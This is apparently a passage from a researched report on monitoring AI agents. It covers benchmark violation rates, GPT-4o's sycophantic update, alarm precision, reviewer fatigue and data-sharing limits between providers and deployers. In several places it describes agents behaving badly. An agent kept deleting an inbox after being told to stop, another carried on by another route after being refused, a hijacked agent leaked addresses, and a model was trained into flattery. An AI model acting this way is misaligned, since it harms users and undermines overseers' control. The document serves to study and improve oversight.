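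Choosing bad training examples by their outcomes worked less well for Yu than choosing them by rule violations. When the examples were runs in which the attacker succeeded, the trained agent almost never fell for an attack, but 22.0% of its runs still contained a violation. When the examples were runs that broke a rule, successful attacks were just as rare and only 10.3% of runs contained a violation, compared with 37.2% before any training. Part of this improvement came from the agent avoiding certain tools altogether. On travel tasks that required it to change something, its success rate fell from 64% to zero.

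### Why the figures differ

| Successful runs | What counted as a violation | Share with a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Sharma and colleagues | Any rule in the instructions, including style | 83% |
| Three models, Cao and colleagues | Forbidden actions, false statements, ignored wishes or questions | 27% to 78% |
| Airline agent without a gate, Yu and colleagues | Forbidden changes to data | 17% |
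| AgentDojo, Yu | Calls the gate would refuse | 12%, or 8% without the gate's mistakes |
| Airline agent without a gate, Yu | Forbidden changes to data | 5% |
| Airline agent with a gate, Yu | Forbidden changes to data | 0.7% |

Most of the difference seems to come from what each study counted. In the airline runs that Cao and colleagues reviewed, GPT-5 made 37 errors, 13 of them forbidden actions, as calculated from the published percentages. Most of the rest were statements that were false or didn't match what the agent did. At most about 11% of GPT-5's successful airline runs therefore contained a forbidden action. The same calculation gives upper limits of 15% for Kimi and just under 30% for Mistral. These figures are much closer to the 17% from NOMOS than the headline numbers are.

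Leaving out false statements would be a mistake, though. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that the return period has ended, the customer loses money they were owed, yet the run may still look fine in the database. But the gated score treats this the same as an unanswered question about delivery times, and Cao and colleagues themselves suggest weighting violations by severity.

Errors by the LLM judges explain little of Mistral's airline figure, which falls from 78% to about 74% when the flags that Cao and colleagues rejected are removed. How the rules are interpreted can matter more, as it did with the two readings of the airline's confirmation rule in the NOMOS tests.

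The low figures are also incomplete. The airline rules in Yu's study apply to changes in data, so they would miss an agent that opened a stranger's booking and changed nothing. A violation spoils the scored result only if it affects something the test scores, which is likely for a forbidden cancellation but unlikely for a skipped identity check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The benchmark studies mostly concern actions that a customer wouldn't see. OpenAI's sycophancy problem was in the replies that users read, but the company's tests still missed it.

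OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

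OpenAI published two explanations within a week. One, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the update's focus on short-term user feedback. It promised changes to training and to the model's instructions, more user testing before a release, and more user control over ChatGPT's personality.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the automated evaluations had generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers on OpenAI's staff who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk before and had researchers working on related problems.

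The company trusted good numbers over a vague feeling among a few experts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The live comparison was weaker evidence than it looked because it wasn't independent of the training. The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's live comparisons use the same kind of ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they use the product. If a model is trained to earn approval, a test that measures approval will tend to show an improvement, whether or not the model has become better for people. OpenAI believes the new signal contributed to the problem by weakening the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks several other changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may also have contributed.

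Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It would also treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the live comparison looked good. It planned an optional early test phase for some releases, and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

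Product teams can fairly point out that a better output check would have caught this fault, since the flattery was in the text. The case is an argument against treating approval as a measure of good behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to see the model's reasoning or activations. To write that check, though, OpenAI would have had to decide beforehand to look for sycophancy, whereas the people who noticed something odd weren't working from a list of faults.

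### When an output check is enough

An output check is an adequate safety signal when any violation that matters would change what the check measures. A model that translates product descriptions and has no tools nearly meets this condition, because it can do little harm except through its text. The check must still cover the harms that matter, such as false safety claims, as well as the fluency of the translation.

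The refund agent is a mixed case. Suppose the shop checks the final state of every run using the payment company's records rather than the agent's own report.

| Rule | Would the final state reveal a violation? |
| --- | --- |
| Pay only to the original card | Yes |
| Refund only within 30 days | Yes, from the delivery and payment dates |
| Write a note | Yes |
| Get approval above $200 | Only if the approval record shows the amount and time |
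| Check identity before opening an order | No |

For the rules about cards and dates, this check would be about as good as reading the trace, though it would still come too late to stop the payment. The shop needs the record of tool calls to check the identity rule and to find unsuccessful attempts and orders that the agent opened without a reason.

Ratings from customers, or from LLM judges that read only the reply, are much weaker evidence than a check of the final state. They can't show whether a payment went through, and they may be higher when a reply has the confident tone that often comes with a false claim. They are still useful for finding unclear or unhelpful replies.

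### What a study of live traffic would need

All the violation counts above come from simulations. The customers were usually language models, some of the tasks were deliberately difficult, and many AgentDojo runs included an attack. A shop with mostly routine requests may have different rates.

To properly measure the gap between output quality and system behaviour, researchers would need random samples of real runs from several companies, including successes and failures by each company's measure. Two reviewers would check every run against the written policy without knowing how it had scored. They would count forbidden actions, false statements and style violations separately, rate the severity of each violation, and include attempts that a gate had blocked.

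Successful runs can account for most violations even when they are less likely than failed runs to contain one. Suppose an airline's agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 95% succeed, and that 3% of the successful runs and 30% of the failed ones contain a violation. There would be 285 violating runs among the 9,500 successes and 150 among the 500 failures, so a team that investigated only failures would miss about two thirds of the violating runs.

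The sample would have to be fairly large. If reviewers found serious violations in 10 of 1,000 successful runs, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If serious violations were as rare as the shop's, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, so the researchers would also have to run checks that cost little on all the traffic, as many product teams do.

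## Can alarms be accurate enough to act on?

Applying a low-compute check to every run produces daily alarms that someone has to deal with. Sceptics argue that serious violations are so rare that nearly all the alarms will be false, and that staff will soon stop reading them. Monitor builders reply that a second check can remove most of the false alarms. Who is right depends on the false positive rate, how often the two checks make the same mistake, and how carefully people read the remaining alarms.

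### Two violations in 10,000 runs

Suppose the shop's monitor catches 95% of serious violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable runs. The agent breaks a serious rule in 2 of its 10,000 daily runs, so an average day brings 1.9 true alarms. The monitor also flags 1% of the other 9,998 runs, which adds about 100 false alarms. In general,

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the share of runs with a violation, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

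| False positive rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Precision | Review time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 1.9 | 1.9% | 8.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.9 | 16% | 1 hour |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1.9 | about 65% | 15 minutes |

At a 1% false positive rate, catching every violation would raise the share of alarms that are right only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good run in 5,300.

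Axelsson's *Base-Rate Fallacy* (2000) argues that when computer intrusions are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. In its example, a system writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be right. Axelsson also expected operators to learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. Beznosov's course slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce the calculation and recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions you expect to find. A 1% error rate can mean 50 false alarms for every violation.

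Measurements from security teams suggest that the problem is real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), however, reports that a typical company gets over 17,000 alerts a week, of which just over half are false. The two figures probably count different things, since an alert can correctly report a strange login that has nothing to do with an attack.

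For agents, too, the false alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per action or per run. Anthropic's command classifier for Claude Code wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions. If its mistakes were independent, a run with four checked actions would have a 1.6% chance of at least one wrong block, and a run with 100 would have a 33% chance. A company that publishes a rate per action should also publish the number of actions per run.

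Very low false alarm rates are also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of good runs, the shop would need about 30,000 good runs without a single false alarm. The learned detectors described earlier were tested on far smaller samples, and those with known false positive rates did much worse than 0.01%. A written rule such as the $200 limit can plausibly reach that rate if the approval records are right.

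### Adding a second check

Suppose the shop sends every alarm from the 1% monitor to a second check, which keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

| | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check | 1.9 | 100 | 1.9% |
| Both checks | 1.7 | 2 | 46% |

The staff now read about four alarms a day, and nearly half are real. But the shop now catches 85.5% of violations instead of 95%.

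Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that these assumptions are plausible. The first stage of its classifier is a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking. Anthropic reports that, on its own, this filter wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. The full classifier wrongly flags 0.4% and misses 17%, so the second stage keeps about 5% of the filter's false alarms and 89% of its true ones.

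A monitor with the same rates per run would have a precision of 4% on the refund agent, up from 0.2%, but it would still raise 40 false alarms a day.

The second check helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 20 of the 100 false alarms are runs like the one with fourteen mugs, which look so odd that both checks always flag them. The second check removes 98% of the other 80, but about 22 false alarms remain and precision is only 7%.

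Claude Code's two stages can make the same mistakes because they receive the same messages and tool calls, and their prompts differ only in the last instruction. Neither stage receives tool results, so if the decisive fact is in one, more reasoning won't recover it. The classifier's main weakness is that it tends to infer consent the user never gave. Anthropic tried rewriting the prompt to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

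The shop could give its second check different evidence. If a baseline monitor flags the mugs case because of its 30 tool calls, the second check could look up the order and the payments, find that all fourteen refunds were owed, and close the alarm. Security teams have built similar systems. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which imitates analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts automatically and pass on the critical ones. Staff should still read a random sample of the closed alarms, because otherwise nobody will notice when the second check closes a real one.

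### How carefully people review

Both calculations assume that the person who responds to an alarm is reliable. The evidence on human reliability is fairly discouraging, although most of it concerns people who approve an agent's requests rather than staff who investigate alarms.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 data. Most of the commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's study with planted commands provides better evidence, because paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the commands they should have rejected. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips the prompts.

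Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste rather than safety, but a plan is also easier to judge than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, for example by showing the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do. An alarm for the shop's staff should therefore show the amount, the order and the missing approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that previews of an action's effects lead to better decisions.

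People approve actions they never asked for even when they have few decisions to make. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

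The standing rules worked worst, blocking 20 percentage points less of the overreach than asking participants to approve each action, and about 14 points less than the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 themselves. Yan's figures imply that the group asked about every action also let through about 40% of the overreach. Tiredness is unlikely to explain that after only 18 decisions. Some participants may have liked the extra action, and nothing real was at stake.

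Reviewers could also miss more true alarms as they tire over a full shift. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 50 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer was sent every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when the reviewer was sent 72% of actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one bad action among many harmless ones. As Turan acknowledges, the simulation's result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, so it shows only what could happen. If the shop's reviewer tired in this way, 100 alarms a day would reduce the average chance of recognising a true one to about 76%.

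The best measurements of what happens when reviewers have more work than they can check come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
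| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed code changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment. The company's target was based on the number of merged changes, so it reflected the gain in speed but not the heavier load or the approvals without comment.

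However, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did quick bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though these measures miss many defects. Perhaps much of the lost review had caught few problems, or the automated reviewers replaced it adequately. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no spending limit, so results may differ at other companies.

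Public code shows a similar pattern among the heaviest users. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. A second person reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 points lower, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents don't explain the whole difference.

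### Before, during or after

Gates, monitors that read a run as it continues and after-the-fact checks also differ in delay and cost.

| Check | Delay | Published cost | What it can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written rule before an action | Microseconds, for NOMOS | No model calls | The action itself |
| Second model before an action | Small, according to Anthropic | A small number of tokens per tool call, according to Anthropic | The action itself |
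| Second model during the run | None unless it pauses the run | Significant compute, according to OpenAI | Later actions in the run |
| Second model after the run | None for the customer | About 2 cents and two minutes per run, for AgentPex | Repeats, and anything still reversible |

Companies publish few exact figures on the cost of monitoring. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a possible small effect on tokens, cost and delay but gives no number. The design keeps the cost down because simple actions skip the classifier, and the classifier's second stage can reuse most of the first stage's processing, since the two share nearly all their input. Since August 2026, Anthropic has not charged Claude Code users on most of its subscription plans for the classifier's tokens.

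The shop can save money in the same way by having a model check only the `issue_refund` call before it runs, rather than all four tool calls in a typical run. If each check took a second, the 12-second kettle refund would take 13 seconds instead of 16.

In the hijacked run, the agent opened 40 customers' orders in 95 seconds and then sent their addresses to a stranger. A rule that let the agent open only the verified customer's orders would have stopped it at the first order belonging to someone else. A monitor that took 20 seconds to react would have let it open about eight customers' orders, but could still have stopped it from sending the addresses. A review the next morning would have found the leak too late to undo it.

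Payments are easier because the shop can delay them to allow a slower check. Its agent already tells customers that a refund takes up to five days, so holding each payment for an hour would inconvenience almost nobody. A two-minute review could then finish before any money moved.

### How accurate an alarm has to be

The precision the shop needs depends on the response. A response is worth its cost if

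precision × harm it prevents > cost of the response.

Suppose stopping a serious violation saves $400 on average and a five-minute review costs $3. Any precision above 0.75% justifies a review, so even the monitor with 100 false alarms a day is worth having. Pausing the agent for ten minutes delays about 70 customers. If that delay costs the shop $100, pausing on an alarm requires a precision of at least 25%. The first check alone doesn't reach that, but the two checks together do.

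Whether a monitor pays for itself depends on how attentive its reviewers are. At a precision of 1.9%, each review costs $3 and prevents about $7.50 of harm if the reviewer recognises every true alarm. If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of true alarms, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, each review would prevent about $1 of harm. Sceptics are therefore right to doubt a monitor that sends 100 mostly false alarms to a bored employee.

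A false alarm does the least harm when the agent can recover without help. Claude Code, for example, usually has to retry only once after a wrong block. Similarly, a customer service agent whose `issue_refund` call fails could check the order again or pass the case to staff.

### What should happen after an alarm

Participants in NIST's workshops asked about authority as well as the missing plan for anomalies. Rao and colleagues quote one participant as asking, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Another asked who was responsible for putting incidents right. The shop should answer these questions before the first alarm, since an employee who suspects a leak at night may not be allowed to shut the agent down.

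Severity levels make the decision faster. When Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions, it scored harm from 0, for fully reversible effects in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage across a company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action, which distinguishes harmful requests from harmful actions the agent took on its own initiative. Four levels could be enough for the refund shop.

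| Level | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Refund without a note | Log it and correct the notes weekly |
| 2 | $180 refund that nobody requested | Hold the payment; a person decides that day |
| 3 | $900 refund without approval | Hold the payment, pause the run and call the manager on duty |
| 4 | Agent opens many strangers' orders | Revoke its credential, stop all its runs and begin an investigation |

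Software outside the agent has to pause it, for example a gateway that refuses its calls. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Refusing a single call may not be enough. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests and the agent carried on by another route, which left the interviewee unsure whether it still respected the intended limit. After a serious block, the monitor should examine the rest of the run more closely.

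If an attacker has copied the agent's secret key, the shop can stop them by revoking the key, but not by pausing the run. If all runs share that key, revoking it also cuts off about seven new customers a minute. A short-lived key for each run would let the shop stop one run without affecting the others.

Staff should save the trace, the alarm, the versions of the agent and monitor, and the state of the affected orders before they repair anything. Restoring the database from a backup could overwrite the only record of what the agent changed.

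**Reversing actions.** The shop can cancel a payment it still holds and restore a deleted note, but it can't take back an address a stranger has read. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints and ways to undo an agent's actions, so people don't have to catch every mistake in advance. The shop could start with checks on the actions it can't undo.

A confirmed violation can become a labelled example, a new rule or a regression test. Such collections grow slowly. Anthropic's set of real excessive actions contains only 52 examples, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The shop's two checks would need about a month to find that many. The shop should also add violations found through complaints and random reviews, or the monitor will learn only from the kinds of violation it already catches.

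False alarms need more careful handling. After the false alarm about the mugs, staff might tell the monitor to ignore any run that consists of small refunds, and a thief could then take hundreds of dollars in $5 payments. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that security teams use to detect attacks, concludes that such exceptions accumulate and persist. If each exception had an expiry date, someone would have to decide whether to renew it.

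### Figures that would settle the dispute

No company appears to publish enough to show how well its alarms work in practice. Anthropic's classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, one of its customers. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but readers can't tell whether it is useful or just irritating without knowing how many of the blocks were correct.

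For each kind of agent, a deployer would have to publish:

- the number of runs, checked actions and alarms per month, by severity
- the share of alarms that proved correct, after each stage of checking
- how often two reviewers agreed on what counted as correct
- an estimate of the violations that no check caught
- the share of planted violations that staff recognised, early and late in a shift
- the time from each alarm to the response, and how much harm had already happened
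- the cost of computing and staff time per 1,000 runs

Agreement between reviewers matters because measured precision depends on who judges the alarms. Turan had a language model judge 125 coding actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. People may agree more than these simulated reviewers did, but a company that has one lenient person label its alarms will report lower precision than a company that uses a strict reviewer.

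Missed violations are the hardest to count. If the shop's monitor catches 95% of them, only about one unflagged run in 100,000 contains one, so reading random runs is hopeless. The shop could instead compare two methods that use different evidence. Suppose the monitor finds 45 violations in a month, a check against the payment company's records finds 40, and 30 are in both lists. If the methods are independent, the total is about

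45 × 40 / 30 = 60.

Together the two methods found 55 violations, so both missed about 5. If they tend to miss the same violations, the true total is higher, and the shop would have to plant some violations itself to find out how much higher.

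## Who should monitor, and how much may they see?

The shop can compare its monitor's findings with the payment company's list because it's allowed to read both. Much of the other evidence about an agent belongs to organisations that have reasons not to share it. A participant in NIST's workshops called this "information asymmetry in monitoring". Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring among the questions the workshops left open.

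| Party | What it knows | What it can't find out alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Traffic from many customers, the model's full reasoning and its activations | Whether a member of staff really approved a refund |
| Shop (the deployer) | Its policy, orders, approvals, complaints and losses | Whether other companies' agents are behaving in the same way |
| Outside auditor | How other companies handle similar problems | Anything that the provider and the shop don't hand over |

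The provider receives more information about the shop than the table suggests. The agent's instructions, which include the refund policy, pass through the provider's servers, and so does every order the agent opens. But the provider can't look up an order the agent never opened, or ask Dana whether she approved a payment.

An auditor has the least reason to hide a problem but depends on others for evidence. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Workshop participants said that outside evaluations are often one-off.

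### When the customer is the attacker

Monitoring by the deployer doesn't protect against harm the deployer intends. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

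The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, and each job looked legitimate on its own.

The requests looked much stranger taken together. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Claude worked on multiple targets at once and resumed campaigns over several days. It also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

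Each victim could have seen only the attack on its own network, so Anthropic, as the provider, was probably the only party that could connect the attacks early on. But outsiders can check very little of its account, because it named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could search for in their own logs. They can't confirm who was behind the campaign, how many intrusions succeeded, or Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic also didn't say when the campaign began, so nobody else can work out how long detection took.

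The provider's view is also limited. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, so it would have missed any part of the campaign that ran on another company's model. Still, such cases aren't isolated, and Anthropic published a further misuse report in September 2026 that covers dozens of groups.

### What only the deployer can recognise

The refund agent's worst mistakes would not stand out in a provider's traffic, because an unrequested $180 refund for a coffee grinder looks like ordinary customer service. A provider's monitor might detect that the traffic contains no request for the refund, but only the shop can check whether the customer asked for it by email, or whether the agent's credential was used for a payment that doesn't appear in any trace.

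A deployer such as a law firm or a hospital may also have promised its clients that nobody else will read their files. Some companies therefore sign zero data retention (ZDR) contracts, under which the provider processes each request but doesn't store the text afterwards. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, these terms don't cover its consumer plans or most of its Team and Enterprise products, so a company has to check each product it uses.

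Under such a contract, the provider can still run a classifier while it answers a request. But after discovering a new kind of attack, it can't reread last week's conversations, as investigators often do to establish how far a problem has spread. Only the shop can keep a full trace of the run, and if it doesn't, nobody can reconstruct the run.

### Personal accounts

Employees sometimes paste work into AI services that their employer hasn't approved, or use an approved service through a personal account. Suppose someone at the shop copies a customer's complaint, with name and address, into a chatbot on a personal phone. The shop has no record of it. The provider has the whole conversation, but the account looks like an ordinary consumer's, so the provider can't easily tell that the text belongs to a shop or that the shop forbids sharing it this way.

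The shop could at least log connections to AI websites from work computers. This would show that someone used a service, but to see what they typed, the shop would have to inspect the contents of employees' web traffic, which is far more intrusive. Giving staff an approved tool that they like is probably the better remedy, though Rao and colleagues note that some people who have an approved tool still use personal accounts.

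### How a provider can study conversations it doesn't read

A provider that monitors millions of conversations faces its own privacy problem. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's attempt to solve it, a system that reports patterns of use without showing analysts the conversations behind them:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code counts things like the number of messages.
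2. **Group.** Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups around central points.
3. **Summarise.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. **Suppress small groups.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
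5. **Review.** Another model grades each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail. Analysts can then browse the rest, from broad topics to narrow ones.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information, meaning details that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first step and to zero in the final descriptions. The grader was also a language model, though it had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

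Clio sorted 94% of a set of artificial conversations into the right topic. For artificial conversations about harmful topics, which matter most for monitoring, it sorted 84% correctly, partly because the models that wrote them tended to avoid producing realistic examples. Running Clio cost an estimated $49 per 100,000 short conversations.

According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a particular customer's behaviour. These limits apply to research into general patterns. Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy review, and can link results to accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then read conversations that the system has flagged.

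The exception makes sense because the privacy protections can hide abusive accounts. In one safety investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. If only three accounts had done this, a rule requiring at least ten accounts per group would have hidden them.

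### Summaries of one user's activity

Clio looks for patterns among many users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a companion method that examines one user at a time. Anthropic had released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button might come from a tester or from someone running a click farm, which makes money from fake clicks on adverts.

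The system first summarises each request and response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries from the same user and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions. If a reviewer agrees that the report looks suspicious, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's other interactions.

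A model can read 400 summaries of 300 tokens each at once, since they total 120,000 tokens. Reading them together can reveal a pattern that a single summary would not, such as 400 clicks on the same advert from one account, which are hard to explain as testing.

Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall patterns harder to measure, because they rely more on inference. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on its written list of harms. The summaries can reveal as much as the originals, so Anthropic applies the same access controls to both.

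### What summaries leave out

Clio's summaries sometimes left out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. For the refund agent, a summary such as "the agent refunded a damaged item" would leave out the amount, the card and the fact that approval was missing. Clio also can't show what a user intended or what happened after the conversation, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it's no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

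Clio's research version would miss the shop's problems for another reason. The shop's agent commits about 60 serious violations a month, which might be enough conversations to form a group. But they all come from one business account, and Clio removes groups that come from too few accounts.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. In spring 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any. They wrote their own questions, and Anthropic says they can publish findings that embarrass it. This gave them more independence than researchers usually get, but Anthropic still ran the analysis and made the final decision on which results to share.

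The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can easily produce misleading results. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will usually report a problem, even when there was none. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic removed the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. The privacy protection prevented anyone from checking this by reading the conversations.

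Leaving a small group out of the results doesn't always hide it. If the results for 100 conversations show 70% with "low frustration" and 29% with "medium", readers can infer that the remaining conversation is "high". Anthropic considers such an inference harmful only if it helps to reveal something about a person or an organisation.

A privacy team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that private details from artificial medical chats leaked despite all the layers of protection. They argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. The pilot included no business customers, so it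 gives no evidence about company agents like the shop's.

### Employees in the traces

Traces contain information about staff as well as customers. The refund agent's log records which refunds Dana approved and when. If the shop also gives employees an internal assistant, the assistant's traces may include questions about their health, pay or a dispute with a manager.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any trace that relates to an identifiable person. The shop needs a legal basis for monitoring, and an employee's consent is rarely valid because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The shop must tell staff what data it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data once it no longer needs them. Systematic monitoring of staff usually also requires a written assessment of the risks to them.

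National workplace rules can go further. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind all EU countries, ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It found that the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring.

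Using the monitor could give the shop additional legal duties. The AI Act lists AI systems that evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, so a monitor that the shop uses to score Dana's work may be high-risk even though the refund agent isn't. Once the postponed rules apply in December 2027, employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system.

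Removing names protects people's privacy less than many companies expect. Anthropic tests its published data against three criteria from draft guidelines by the EU's data protection board: nobody should be able to single out a person, link the data to other records about them, or infer something specific about them. If the shop replaces "Dana" with "approver 3" but keeps the times, anyone with the staff rota can work out who approved a refund at 2 a.m.

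Reviewers' privacy conflicts with oversight here, because the shop can't find out whether reviewers have stopped reading alarms without measuring their work. It could report average review times for the team, and let a monitor check that an authorised person approved a refund without showing who it was. An investigator would still need the name if a $900 refund turned out to be fraudulent. Limiting who can look up the name, and recording each lookup, would protect Dana without weakening the audit.

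### Ways to divide the work

Privacy law and contracts also make it harder to combine evidence. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis that found that activity logs may contain personal data companies can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and answers for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, be stored for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. Business customers objected. Under Anthropic's response, eligible customers can temporarily use some of the models without storage, for their own internal applications. These terms are narrower than the reversal described in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic then wants to move these customers to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to introduce in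 phases from autumn 2026. This system combines automated monitoring with the option to keep the stored data in a cloud that the customer controls.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Cloud companies can also monitor for abuse. One AWS setting lets AWS keep data for this purpose without sharing it with the model's provider, but some models require a setting that allows sharing.

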